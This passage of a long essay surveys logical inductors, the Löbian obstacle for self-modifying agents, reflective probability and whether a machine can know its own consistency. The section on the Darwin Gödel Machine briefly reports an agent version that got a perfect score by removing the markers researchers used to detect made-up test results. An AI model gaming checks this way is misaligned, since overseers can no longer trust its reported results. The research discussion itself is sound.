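A machine that satisfies the three conditions ends up giving this true sentence probability 0. If PA is sound, PA never refutes the sentence, so the machine violates non-dogmatism. Making the machine more coherent would not fix this, because the sentence d shows that full coherence is incompatible with the first two conditions.

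Jeroslow's theorem implies a similar choice for machines that only accept or reject sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues kept coherence and non-dogmatism, so their inductor has to give some true Π1 sentences, including Con(PA), a limiting probability below 1. The consistency guesser avoids the choice because it answers only one kind of question and does not combine its answers with deduction. An inductor over PA + Con(PA) would give Con(PA) probability 1 because it is an axiom, but the same uncertainty would then apply to the consistency of this larger theory.

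### How long it takes

Nearly all of these results describe what happens in the limit. By Theorem 4.9.2, for example, confidence in the absence of contradictions tends to 1, but the theorem doesn't specify when that confidence will reach 99%.

No program can compute, for every sentence p and every margin ε, a day after which the price of p stays above 1 − ε if T proves p. Suppose one could. Then we could decide whether T proves p by running two searches side by side. The first looks for a proof of p. The second tries smaller and smaller margins and looks for a day after the computed one on which the price is 1 − ε or less. If T proves p, only the first search succeeds. If T doesn't prove p, the limiting price is below $1 by non-dogmatism, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide which sentences a consistent theory with ordinary arithmetic proves.

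The definition also doesn't restrict the prices on any particular day. By Theorem 4.6.1, changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. It could give "1 + 1 = 2" probability 0 for the first billion days and still satisfy every theorem above. There is therefore no guarantee that its probability for Con(PA) on a given day means anything.

Running the algorithm also takes far too much computation. To keep each copy of a trader within its budget, the program calculates the value of that copy's holdings in every open world. If the traders deal in 100 sentences that the listed theorems do not yet connect, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways to label them true or false. The program then searches for suitable prices by trying lists of fractions one after another. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".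 They note that a stricter limit on the traders' computing time would allow a faster inductor, but it would miss more patterns.

The algorithm also neither chooses which sentences to focus on nor acts on its probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents that do act on their probabilities preserve their own properties over time. A logical inductor provides part of what this requires, since it learns, with some exceptions, to trust its later probabilities.

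## Trusting one's own future reasoning: the Löbian obstacle for agents

A machine that acts over a long period relies on conclusions it has not reached yet. If it leaves a decision until tomorrow, it relies on deciding well then, and if it writes a better program, it relies on that program's decisions. A machine that acts only on proofs must therefore prove that these later decisions will be good. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff explained why it cannot in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a draft report MIRI released in 2013. According to *Seeking Collaborators*, a project description by Abram Demski, a set of properties "tiles" if an agent and a successor that both have those properties will never modify themselves in a way that changes those properties.

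### The statement the agent cannot prove

Suppose an agent's goal is to avoid some kind of harm, and let S(a) be the sentence "act a is safe". The agent does a only after it finds a T-proof of S(a). It now considers building a faster successor with the same goal, the same theory T and the same rule. Building is itself an act, so the agent needs a proof that it is safe, and for this it must prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. The natural argument is:

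1. If the successor does a, it has found a T-proof of S(a).
2. So if the successor does a, then □S(a).
3. If □S(a), then S(a).
4. So if the successor does a, then S(a).

The agent can prove lines 1 and 2 by reading the successor's code. Line 3 is reflection for every act the successor might choose. By Löb's theorem, T proves line 3 for a given act only if T also proves that the act is safe. The agent would in effect have to find all the safety proofs itself, but a successor is meant to handle situations the agent has not analysed.

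The agent cannot even prove that its successor will avoid acts the agent has proved unsafe. Suppose T proves that opening a certain valve is unsafe. To show that the successor will leave the valve shut, the agent would have to prove "T does not prove that opening the valve is safe", and a consistent T proves no sentence of this form. A device like Rosser's solves this problem. If the successor rejects any act for which it finds a proof of danger shorter than any proof of safety, the agent can check by calculation that no proof shorter than its own shows that opening the valve is safe. This doesn't help with acts that nobody has analysed yet.

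Everything the successor does is still safe if T is sound, and a designer who believes that T is sound can conclude this. The agent cannot reason this way, because T does not prove its own soundness.

The designer also could not simply allow the agent to use line 3, as Yudkowsky's *procrastination paradox* shows. An agent has to press a button but can do so on any day. It may wait if it can prove that it will press the button later. With line 3 available, it reasons, "Tomorrow I will do only what I have proved will lead to the button being pressed. So the button will be pressed, and I can wait today." It reasons the same way every day and never presses the button.

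### Successors with weaker theories

The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be T, and let each later theory add reflection for the one before. An agent that uses T₅ can prove line 3 for a successor that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃. The agent that uses T₀ has no weaker theory on the list for its successor. An agent that starts at stage ω, which contains reflection for every finite stage, can pick a successor at stage 1,000 or stage 1,000,000, but that choice limits how many generations can follow. Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the chain ends wherever it starts. Each successor also uses a weaker theory than its designer, although the designer presumably wanted a more capable successor.

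Benja Fallenstein, a mathematician who worked with MIRI, found in 2013 that the chain can continue forever if each theory only has to prove the next one consistent. Consistency is enough if S(a) is a Π1 sentence, such as "no harm follows from a at any later time", because a consistent theory proves no false Π1 sentence.

One such chain uses the finite stages reached by adding consistency statements to PA. Let Tₙ now be PA plus the axiom

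"if x codes the first contradiction in ZFC and x is at least n, then stage x − n is consistent".

Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent by considering two cases. If ZFC is consistent, so is Tₙ₊₁, because ZFC proves all the axioms of Tₙ₊₁. If ZFC has a first contradiction x, a calculation shows that x is greater than n. Given x, Tₙ₊₁ amounts to stage x − n, which is consistent by the axiom of Tₙ.

If ZFC is consistent, no such x exists, so all the added axioms are true and the chain never ends. But the theories become weaker at every step, and the method covers only Π1 goals.

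### A theory with an adjustable parameter

Fallenstein also proposed a theory that an agent can pass on unchanged, an approach known as *parametric polymorphism*. The theory, R, is PA with a new symbol K for an unspecified natural number. For every sentence φ(K), it has the axiom

"if K > 0 and R proves φ(K), then φ(K − 1)".

R thus trusts its own theorems after lowering K by one. This is safe if PA is sound. When K is 0, the new axioms are vacuously true, so all theorems of R are true. The axioms are therefore also true when K is 1, so all theorems are true then too, and so on for every value of K.

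The agent now looks for a proof that its act causes no harm for K steps. Suppose building the successor takes one harmless step, and the successor will act only on a proof in R that its own act causes no harm for K steps. The agent may then conclude that no harm occurs for K − 1 steps after the first, which makes K steps in total. If K is 0, there is nothing to prove. The agent therefore approves a successor that uses R, and that successor can approve another. Since the theorems of R hold for every value of K, no generation ever causes harm.

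The argument works because the agent can extend "no harm so far" one step at a time, but it fails for a goal such as eventually pressing a button. R proves "if K > 0 and R proves that the button will be pressed, then it will be pressed", but R cannot prove K > 0, because its theorems also hold when K is 0. The procrastination paradox suggests that an agent should not have this kind of trust anyway.

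### Proofs on another machine's screen

The obstacle also affects an agent that never builds anything. In a post on "naturalistic trust", Fallenstein imagines an agent that finds a theorem prover for T in its surroundings, with a lemma A on its screen. The agent can check that the prover works correctly, and so can prove □A, but it cannot conclude A. If the agent had found the same proof itself, it would accept A.

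Nik Weaver suggested a more permissive rule, under which the agent may do a if T proves any of S(a), □S(a), □□S(a), and so on. Suppose the agent can prove that A implies S(a). Then it can also prove that □A implies □S(a), and it learns □A from the screen. It therefore proves □S(a) and may do a.

If T is sound, the permissive rule allows only safe acts, because a sound theory proves □S(a) only if it also proves S(a). Consistency is not enough, because the consistent theory U, which is PA plus the negation of Con(PA), proves □A for every A. The rule would therefore allow an agent that uses U to do anything.

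Fallenstein also noticed that such an agent does not fully trust other machines that follow its own rule. Suppose the prover displays a lemma as soon as it has proved A, □A, □□A or any longer sentence in this series, without showing which. The agent then knows only that the prover has proved A with some number of boxes in front of it, possibly zero, and no clause in the agent's rule covers this case. Fallenstein defends the agent's refusal to accept the lemma with a parable in which a mathematician accepts a theorem on the word of her thesis advisor, who relied on an earlier advisor, and so on. If nobody can say how long the chain is, there may be no proof at the end of it.

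In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) reports that basic tiling seems to work if an agent proves that safety proofs will exist in the future instead of proving safety directly, an idea he notes is at least 13 years old. The agent has less to prove because lines 1 and 2 of the original argument already show that the successor will have a proof for everything it does. With this method, the designer still has to take the step from "has a safety proof" to "is safe".

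### Logics without Löb's theorem

Löb's proof uses the principle P3, that if p has a proof, then "p has a proof" has one too. The corresponding principle for beliefs is *positive introspection*, which states that if an agent believes p, it also believes that it believes p. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, points out that the standard logics of belief combine positive introspection with the axiom that an agent never believes a contradiction. If the agent can also form self-referential sentences, the reasoning behind Gödel's second theorem shows that it believes a contradiction, because it believes every axiom, including the one that states its own consistency. The usual logics of knowledge fail in a similar way because they assume that whatever an agent knows is true.

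Ahrenbach drops positive introspection and keeps the other assumptions. He adds the condition that an agent believes p only if it does not believe that it fails to know p. Requiring the agent to believe that it *knows* p would be too strong because, since agents believe what they know, this would bring back positive introspection.

An agent of this kind may believe something without believing that it does. This can't happen with a proving machine whose beliefs are PA's theorems, because PA proves P3, but Feferman's cautious prover violates P3.

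Ahrenbach's logics also fail for self-referential agents, for a reason unrelated to Löb's theorem. Consider the sentence "I do not know this sentence". If the agent knew it, it would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know it, which is what the sentence states. This proves the sentence, and agents in these logics know everything provable, so the agent does know it, which is a contradiction. The argument uses only the self-referential sentence and two assumptions that Ahrenbach keeps, that knowledge is true and that it includes every theorem. It does not use positive introspection. His consistency proofs use models that cannot contain such a sentence.

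### Probabilities that are almost right about themselves

Replacing belief with probability does not remove the paradoxes as long as the agent's self-knowledge is exact. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers the principle that if a sentence has probability 1, so does the claim that it has probability 1. Let λ be a sentence stating that λ does not have probability 1. If λ had probability 1, then by the principle "λ has probability 1" would also have probability 1, and so would the negation of λ. A sentence and its negation cannot both have probability 1, so λ does not have probability 1. That is what λ states, so the axioms prove λ. But whatever the axioms prove has probability 1, so λ has probability 1 after all, which is a contradiction.

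In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that a very small loss of precision avoids this. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes their result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem. Although a language cannot contain its own truth predicate, it can contain a symbol P for its own probabilities.

They add the symbol P to the language of a theory T and look for a coherent assignment of probabilities to all sentences, including those that mention P. Every theorem of T must have probability 1. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b, the assignment must also satisfy the *reflection principle*:

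if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The converse cannot also hold, as *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains. Let G be the sentence "P(G) < 1". If both directions held, P(G) would be less than 1 if and only if "P(G) < 1" had probability 1. But that sentence is G, so P(G) would be less than 1 if and only if P(G) equalled 1, which is impossible.

Yudkowsky's announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, illustrates the weaker principle with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%" (W).

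- If P(W) were 0.2, the principle would give probability 1 to "P(W) < 0.3". That sentence is W, so P(W) would be 1.
- If P(W) were 0.4, the principle would give probability 1 to "P(W) > 0.3", so P(W) would be 0.
- If P(W) is 0.3, the principle gives probability 1 to "0.2999 < P(W) < 0.3001" and to every narrower range around 0.3. It doesn't settle whether P(W) is below 0.3, so "P(W) < 0.3" can have probability 0.3, as it should.

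For the same reason, P(G) must be 1. The assignment therefore gives probability 1 to the false sentence "P(G) < 1". It also gives probability 1 to "P(G) > r" for every fraction r below 1, such as 0.999, so the error is smaller than any positive fraction.

To prove that such an assignment exists, Christiano and his colleagues take any coherent assignment and list all true statements of the form "a < P(φ) < b" about it. They consider the set of all coherent assignments that give these statements probability 1. A generalisation of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem shows that some assignment belongs to the set built from it, and so satisfies the reflection principle.

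This assignment cannot give probability 1 to the general claim that it is coherent and satisfies the principle. If it did, it would also give probability 1 to the claim that G, the sentence "P(G) < 1", is false, because that follows from the general claim. To see why, suppose P(G) < 1. Then P(G) < b for some fraction b below 1, and by the principle "P(G) < b" has probability 1. But "P(G) < b" implies G, so P(G) = 1, which contradicts the supposition. Hence P(G) = 1 and G is false. Since the assignment would give this conclusion probability 1, P(G) would be 0. The principle would then give probability 1 to "P(G) < 0.5", which implies G, so P(G) would also be 1.

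### Why no program can compute these probabilities

The fixed-point theorem gives no method for calculating the assignment, and no program can calculate it. The assignment gives probability 1 to every sentence that T proves and 0 to every sentence that T refutes. If a program could calculate each probability to within 0.1, a second program could use it to answer "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one. Let D be a sentence that T proves equivalent to "the second program answers no about D". If the second program answers "yes", T can verify this by calculation and so refutes D. If it answers "no", T proves D, so the program is wrong either way.

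A machine can still approximate one such assignment in the limit. If an assignment violates a requirement, it does so by a definite margin that a finite search can detect. A program that could look up whether other programs halt could therefore divide the possible values into smaller and smaller ranges, always keeping a combination of ranges that no search ever rules out completely. By McCarthy and Shapiro's theorem, a two-tape machine can reproduce this procedure by making guesses and revising them.

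This would be impossible if the probabilities also had to be 1 for every true sentence of arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) uses Tarski's theorem to show that such probabilities cannot be defined in arithmetic, but whatever a machine can guess in the limit is definable in arithmetic.

Even with the right probabilities, an agent might choose badly. A reader of the announcement gave an example in which option B pays 5, and option A pays 10 if a certain sentence is false and 0 if it is true. The sentence states that its own probability is below 0.1, so its probability is 0.1 and A is worth 9 on average. But if the agent gives probability 1 to choosing B, the reflection principle puts no useful limit on what it expects given that it chooses A. Under that condition, it may give the sentence a probability above one half, which makes A worth less than 5. So it chooses B, as it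 predicted. Yudkowsky wrote that the Löbian obstacle would remain until someone had a computable version of the theory and showed how a self-modifying agent could use it.

### What a logical inductor expects of its later self

A logical inductor achieves something similar with probabilities that a program can compute each day. Garrabrant and colleagues proved an *introspection theorem* (Theorem 4.11.1) about sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that a program can list efficiently. The theorem applies to any range from a to b and any margin that shrinks to 0 at an efficiently computable rate. On day n, the inductor assigns one probability to φₙ and another to the sentence "today's probability of φₙ is between a and b".

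- On days when the probability of φₙ is inside the range by more than the margin, the inductor's probability for this sentence approaches 1.
- On days when it is outside the range by more than the margin, the inductor's probability for this sentence approaches 0.

For example, let φₙ be "the nth digit of π is a 7". If no efficient method can predict the digits, the inductor's probability for φₙ on day n approaches 10%. The theorem implies that the inductor becomes almost certain that this probability is between 5% and 15%, and almost certain that it isn't between 20% and 30%.

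The theorem doesn't cover probabilities close to the edge of the range, which is where the liar sentence's probability ends up. Suppose the sentence for day n is true exactly if its probability that day is below 30%. Theorem 4.11.2 shows that its probability on day n approaches 30% as n grows, as in Christiano's solution.

The *self-trust theorem* (Theorem 4.12.4) compares the inductor's probability for φₙ on day n with the one it will have on a later day f(n). Choose a threshold p and a small width δ. Let I be 0 if the later probability is at most p, 1 if it is above p + δ, and in between let it rise steadily from 0 to 1. Write Eₙ for the value that the inductor expects on day n, and count φₙ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Then

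Eₙ(φₙ × I) is at least p × Eₙ(I),

apart from a shortfall that tends to 0 as n grows.

Suppose that on day 100 an inductor gives a conjecture a probability of 25%. It also gives a 20% chance that its probability on day 10,000 will be 95%, and an 80% chance that it will be 7.5%. The expected later probability is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 7.5% = 25%, the same as today's. Another theorem shows that the two always agree in the limit. With a threshold of 90% and a width of 1%, Eₙ(I) is 0.2. If we ignore the shortfall, the chance that the later probability is high *and* the conjecture is true must be at least 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%. Dividing by the 20% chance that the later probability is high shows that, on that condition, the inductor gives the conjecture a probability of at least 90% today, compared with 25% without it.

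The inductor can trust its later probabilities because it tolerates small errors and does not treat them as certain. Löb's theorem prevents a proving machine from trusting its later proofs in this way.

The rise of I must be gradual for the same reason. Consider the sentence "on day f(n), this sentence has a probability of at most 90%". It is false whenever its later probability is even slightly above 90%, so an inductor should not trust that higher probability. But the later probability will be very close to 90%, where I is close to 0, so the theorem requires almost nothing.

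Self-trust also does not imply that the later probabilities are accurate. An inductor over U assigns the true sentence Con(U) a probability that tends to 0, yet it learns to trust its later probabilities just as an inductor over PA does.

An agent would need more than these theorems to decide whether to build a successor. They don't specify which action to choose. They also give no date by which the errors are small, so in the example, the shortfall on day 100 could be larger than the 18%. And they concern the inductor's own later probabilities, not those of a successor with a different program.

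### Agents that choose whether to modify themselves

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport prove, under several assumptions, that an agent following *updateless decision theory* never strictly prefers to modify itself. Such an agent chooses whichever overall policy for responding to observations looks best by the probabilities it started with, rather than choosing each act by its current probabilities. If it expects its later self to carry out that policy anyway, it gains nothing by rewriting itself.

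The result rules out only a strict preference, so the agent may still modify itself when it considers both options equally good. It also assumes the agent knows that its later choices will be the best ones. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* allows some error in this assumption. If the error is at most 0.01 units of utility, no self-modification looks better to the agent than staying unchanged by more than 0.01. The proof uses the assumption only once, so the error does not grow.

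For the agent to become stable as it learns, the error must tend to 0 uniformly over all the modifications the agent could make, since each leads to different later observations. The logical inductor's theorems do not guarantee this, because they show that the error vanishes for each efficiently computable sequence of sentences, but at a speed that may differ between sequences. *Seeking Collaborators* invited researchers to develop decision theories inspired by updateless decision theory and try to prove tiling theorems for them, in a programme that ran from January to April 2025.

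### Proving an improvement or testing it

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, proposed in 2003, rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. If the benefit depends on later rewrites that the new version will justify in the same theory, the machine faces the Löbian obstacle. The *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues presented in 2025, tests its changes instead of proving that they help. It keeps an archive of coding agents, has a language model propose changes to an agent's code, and runs each new version on programming tasks. Versions that work join the archive, and later changes can start from any of them, so a bad change need not be permanent. Over one series of changes, the score on SWE-bench, a set of software problems from real projects, rose from 20% to 50%. No theorem guarantees that a version that does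 well on the tests will do well elsewhere. In an experiment meant to stop agents from making up results for tests they had not run, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect made-up results.

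## Whether an inferred truth about itself counts as knowledge

If PA is consistent, the consistency guesser is right about PA from its first step. A program that calls every theory consistent is also right about PA, but few people would say it knows anything about PA. Knowledge usually requires good grounds as well as a true belief. The guesser bases its answer on a search that has found no contradiction, so whether it knows that PA is consistent depends partly on how strongly such a search supports that answer.

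### Evidence from a search that finds nothing

Mathematicians have worked with ZFC for about a century without deriving a contradiction. Paseau (2021), in *Arithmetic, enumerative induction and size bias*, remarks that philosophers often mention this as evidence of consistency but have hardly examined it. Among those he cites, Hartry Field thinks someone would probably have found an inconsistency by now if there were one, while Dan Waxman considers the support "fairly weak". John Mayberry also gives weight to set theorists' searches for contradictions in much stronger systems. Any contradiction in ZFC would be a contradiction in every system that contains ZFC, so those searches count in its favour too.

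The philosopher Alan Baker once denied, in *Is There A Problem Of Induction For Mathematics?* (2007), that checking instances gives any support to a claim about all numbers. He pointed out that we can check only numbers we can write down, and infinitely many numbers are larger than all of these, so any sample we check is biased towards small numbers. Size also affects a number's properties. Primes and squares, for example, become rarer as numbers get larger. We therefore have no reason to expect the rest of the numbers to resemble the sample.

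Some conjectures have failed in this way. In 1919, after checking the first 1,500 numbers, George Pólya conjectured that for every n above 1, at least half of the numbers up to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeated factors. The first exception is n = 906,150,257. The logarithmic integral, a standard estimate of the number of primes up to x, is too high for every x that anyone has checked, but J. E. Littlewood proved in the 1910s that it is sometimes too low. The first such x is no larger than about 1.4 × 10³¹⁶. The same worry applies to proofs, since every proof that a person or computer has produced is short compared with almost all possible proofs.

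Waxman and Sean Walsh object that our observations of nature are biased too, because they all come from our own neighbourhood in space and time, yet we generalise from them. Baker answers that we have no reason to think an object's distance from us affects how it behaves, but we do know that a number's size affects how it behaves.

Paseau's own challenge uses probabilities. If we are 70% confident that every number passes some test, and learning that the first million pass would raise this only to 70.1%, then we must already be 0.7/0.701, or about 99.86%, confident that the first million will pass. If we also divide the remaining numbers into blocks of a million and treat all the blocks as independent, their probabilities of passing multiply to 70%, so at most 248 later blocks can be less certain to pass than the first. This refutes a sceptic who holds that larger numbers always provide a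 better test, but not one who asks for a more varied sample, as Baker did.

Baker has since withdrawn his conclusion in *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics* (2024). He still considers the numbers up to 1,000 a biased sample but now thinks that the bias helps. Notable numbers are concentrated in this range, including extreme cases such as 2, the only even prime. Exceptions tend to occur among such numbers, so a conjecture that holds for them has passed a severe test. Similarly, a claimed limit on human strength is more credible if 1,000 professional athletes have failed to exceed it than if 1,000 randomly chosen people have.

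This defence is less convincing for proofs. Longer proofs can combine more axioms, although a theory's short proofs include the simplest ways of applying its axioms to extreme cases, where the best-known paradoxes arose. Any proof of a contradiction can also be made longer by adding unnecessary lines. Paseau's calculation still applies if we ask which block of proofs contains the first contradiction. It shows that only finitely many blocks can be more likely than the first block to contain it, but not that anyone could search them.

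The axioms a proof uses may also matter more than its length. Paseau imagines someone who distrusts one of ZFC's axioms. This person can learn little about the proofs that use the axiom from proofs that avoid it, however many there are. Similarly, most proofs in number theory apply induction only to properties with few quantifiers, so they hardly test PA's other induction axioms.

### A contradiction that nobody could find

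Let B be PA plus the axiom "PA has a contradiction of at most 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". B is inconsistent whether or not PA is. If PA is inconsistent, so is B, because B contains PA. If PA is consistent, the new axiom is false, and PA can refute it with a proof that checks every string of up to 10¹⁰⁰ symbols.

Suppose PA is consistent. A contradiction in B could be turned, with little added length, into a PA proof that PA has no contradiction of 10¹⁰⁰ symbols or fewer. By Friedman's lower bound, such a proof must be very long. If the exponent in the bound were 1/2, the proof would have at least about 10⁵⁰ symbols, and a machine that printed 10¹⁸ symbols a second would need more than 10²⁴ years to write it down. Throughout that time, the guesser would classify B as consistent, on the same kind of evidence as for PA.

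A failed search for a contradiction supports a theory's consistency only to the extent that the search would have been likely to find a contradiction if there were one. Suppose we start 50% confident that a theory is consistent. If the search had a 90% chance of finding a contradiction in an inconsistent theory of the same kind, our confidence should rise to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 91%. If the chance was 99%, it should rise to 99%. For theories like B the chance is practically zero, so the search should leave our confidence at 50%.

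A short argument shows that B is inconsistent. PA can carry out the same argument, so a machine that reads PA's theorems about B can quickly learn that B is inconsistent without finding a contradiction in B. A logical inductor can use such theorems, but the guesser does not. Nobody has a comparable argument that PA is inconsistent.

### Three systems that failed

We can estimate how soon people discover that a theory is inconsistent by looking at systems that logicians proposed in good faith. Charlesworth (2016), in *A Theorem about Computationalism and "Absolute" Truth*, quotes the logician Martin Davis, who names Frege, Haskell Curry, Alonzo Church, W. V. Quine and Rosser as great logicians who proposed systems that turned out to be inconsistent.

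Frege published the first volume of his system in 1893. One of its axioms implied that every property determines the class of things that have it. In 1902, Bertrand Russell wrote to him that this led to a contradiction, because the class of all classes that are not members of themselves would be a member of itself exactly if it were not.

Church published a new foundation for logic in 1932 and revised it the next year. In 1935 his students Kleene and Rosser published a proof that the system was inconsistent. In 1942 Rosser derived a contradiction about the ordinal of all ordinals in the system from Quine's 1940 book *Mathematical Logic*.

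All three contradictions were found within a decade, whereas PA and ZFC have been used for much longer, and far more heavily, without anyone finding one. That makes a similar contradiction in either system unlikely. But the record could never include a contradiction whose derivation is too long for anyone to find, so it gives little information about how common such contradictions are.

Most logicians also have other reasons to trust PA. Its axioms seem plainly true of the natural numbers, and true axioms never lead to a contradiction. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen also proved PA consistent, using a weak arithmetic plus induction along a computable order much longer than the natural numbers. Its length is the ordinal ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Neither reason depends on how far anyone has searched for a contradiction. But both rely on assumptions that go beyond PA, and as the Internet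 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* notes, one can question the consistency of such assumptions too.

### Knowing as proving something true

Under the definition Marchal takes from Plato, a proving machine knows p if it proves p and p is true. If Kp stands for "□p and p", then T proves Kp → p for every p, because p is part of Kp. T also proves that if the machine knows p, it knows that it knows p, since □p implies □□p by condition P3.

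If T is sound, Kp and □p are true for the same sentences p. But T cannot prove this, so the laws it can prove about K differ from those it can prove about □. Robert Goldblatt and George Boolos found the logic of K in the late 1970s. For formulas built with K instead of □, the counterparts of G and G* coincide, so a sound machine can prove every true law of this kind.

The gap disappears because K is too weak to express the truths in it. "The machine does not know that 0 = 1" is trivially true even of an inconsistent theory, because 0 = 1 is false. Con(T) can still be stated using □, but the machine knows it under this definition only if it proves it. The machine can even prove that it doesn't know Con(T), because knowing it would require both Con(T) and □Con(T), and T proves that Con(T) implies ¬□Con(T).

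The machine can write down Kp for each sentence p, but no single formula of arithmetic expresses "the machine knows the sentence with code x" for every x. *Proving that the Mind Is Not a Machine?* (Stern 2018) credits the underlying paradox to John Myhill and Richard Montague, who showed that a knowledge predicate that applies to sentences leads to a contradiction if everything known is true and every theorem is known. The contradiction comes from the sentence "I do not know this sentence", which also defeats Ahrenbach's logics. A machine therefore cannot define its own knowledge in general, though it can define its own provability.

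### What would let inferred truths in

To count inferred truths as knowledge, we have to define knowing p as something weaker than proving p. Suppose we say that a machine knows p if p is true and the machine always asserts p from some stage on. Then the guesser knows Con(T) whenever T is consistent, but T cannot prove that the guesser knows it, because T would then also prove Con(T).

This definition still counts answers that are correct by luck as knowledge, including those of the program that calls every theory consistent. We can exclude that program by requiring the machine's method to be reliable, meaning that it settles on the right answer for every theory in some class. The guesser's method is reliable for all theories.

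B shows that reliability in the limit is not enough to give the guesser knowledge at any particular time, because the guesser would give the wrong answer about B for longer than anyone could wait. If knowing something today requires that the machine would already have detected any mistake in its answer, we have to restrict the class to theories whose shortest contradiction, if there is one, is short enough for the search to have found. A machine that has searched PA far enough then knows Con(PA), provided that PA belongs to this class.

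Philosophers disagree about whether the machine also needs a reason to think that PA belongs to the class. Some hold that knowledge requires only a method that is actually reliable in the circumstances. On this view, a machine can know Con(PA) without being certain of it or being able to show that it knows it. Others require the knower to have evidence that the method is reliable. The machine would then need evidence about theories like PA, such as the record of Frege's, Church's and Quine's systems. That evidence is itself inductive, so it would not make the machine certain either.

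### Truthful machines that don't know which program they are

Another approach treats knowledge as a new notion with its own axioms. In the 1980s the logician William Reinhardt added a knowledge operator, K, to the language of arithmetic. K applies to formulas rather than to their codes, which rules out the sentence "I do not know this sentence". Under his axioms, a machine knows the axioms of arithmetic and the logical consequences of what it knows, and whatever it knows is true. If it knows something, it knows that it knows it. It also knows all these axioms about knowledge, so it knows that whatever it knows is true.

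Reinhardt proved that such a machine cannot know which program lists its knowledge. If it did, it could use that program to construct another program, e, that prints a number n exactly when the machine knows "program n never prints n". Asking whether e ever prints e then leads to a contradiction.

1. If e printed e, the machine would know "program e never prints e".
2. Whatever the machine knows is true, so e would never print e. This contradicts the assumption that it does.
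3. So e never prints e.
4. The machine can follow this argument, so it knows that e never prints e.
5. By its construction, e therefore prints e, which contradicts line 3.

The machine may still know that *some* program lists its knowledge. Reinhardt conjectured that this was consistent with his axioms, and Timothy Carlson proved it in 2000. Carlson's machine can follow the first three lines without knowing which program e is. It concludes that, for some program e, "e never prints e" is true but unknown to it.

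In *A Machine That Knows Its Own Code* (2014), Samuel Alexander showed that a machine whose knowledge is all true can know exactly which program it is if it does not also know that it is truthful. Similarly, □ refers to PA's own axioms, but PA cannot prove the reflection schema □φ → φ.

| Does the machine know that it is truthful? | What does it know about its program? | Is this possible? |
|---|---|---|
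| yes | which program it is | no (Reinhardt) |
| yes | only that there is one | yes (Carlson) |
| no | which program it is | yes (Alexander) |

A machine like Case's robot, which reads its program in a mirror, therefore cannot count both its reading and its truthfulness as knowledge, but it can treat one of them as an inference. Suppose a machine like Carlson's reads its code and correctly guesses which program lists its knowledge. It can then construct e and infer that e never prints e. This is true, but the machine does not know it in Reinhardt's sense. If the machine added this sentence to its knowledge, a different program would list what it knows, and the same argument would yield a new sentence that it could infer but would not know.

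Gödel had left room for such an inference in a 1972 note to the logician Hao Wang, quoted in *The Mathematical Objection* (Copeland, 2008). He wrote that a theorem-proving machine equivalent to human mathematical intuition might exist, and that people might even discover it empirically. But by his account they could not prove that it is equivalent to their intuition, or even that it yields only correct theorems about numbers.

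These results depend on treating knowledge as an operator. If we want a predicate of sentences instead, we need a theory of truth that blocks the paradoxes, and different theories give different answers. Peter Koellner used a theory of Feferman's and found that it neither proves nor refutes the claim that some program lists everything the mind can prove. Stern used another theory, called KF, and refuted a version of the claim:

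1. Suppose the mind's theorems are those of some theory in classical logic. That theory proves "λ or not λ", where λ is the liar sentence "λ is not true".
2. Whatever the mind can prove is true, so "λ or not λ" is true.
3. In KF, an "or" sentence is true only if one of its parts is true. Either part leads to a contradiction.

But Stern's proof shows more about KF than about minds. KF also proves sentences that it classifies as not true, and it does not classify Stern's conclusion as true. His first step also assumes that every candidate theory includes classical logic, even where KF's notion of truth does not follow it.

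### Putnam's argument about inductive reasoners

Reinhardt's theorem concerns a machine whose knowledge is always true. In *Reflexive Reflections* (1985), Putnam extended Gödel's reasoning to methods that include induction and may lead to errors. He concluded that if a program describes how we ideally ought to reason, we could never be justified in accepting that it does. His argument rests on four premises, which are roughly as follows.

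1. Some program P prints exactly the sentences that an ideal reasoner is justified in accepting, whether by proof or by induction.
2. The reasoner is justified in accepting that P is this program.
3. The reasoner is justified in accepting whatever clearly follows from sentences that it is justified in accepting. It is never justified in accepting both a sentence and its negation, and it is justified in accepting that this is so.
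4. If P prints a sentence, the reasoner can verify this by calculation. The reasoner is justified in accepting this premise too.

Let C be a sentence equivalent to "P never prints C". Suppose P prints C. By premise 1, the reasoner is then justified in accepting C. By premise 4, it is also justified in accepting that P prints C, and therefore the negation of C. This contradicts premise 3, so P never prints C. The reasoner can follow this argument using only what it is justified in accepting, so it is justified in accepting C. By premise 1, P then prints C, which contradicts the conclusion that it never does.

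At least one premise must be false, and Putnam rejects premise 2. Unlike Gödel's theorem, his conclusion also rules out empirical justification for accepting that P is our program. Psychologists might observe people reasoning and correctly propose P as the account of how they should reason, but on Putnam's argument nobody could be justified in accepting it.

In *Gödel, Putnam, and Functionalism* (2008), the philosopher Jeff Buechner objects that Gödel's theorems limit what we can establish with mathematical certainty but leave open whether we can justify the same claims with less than certainty. To apply this objection to the argument, we have to identify which premise fails when acceptance is uncertain.

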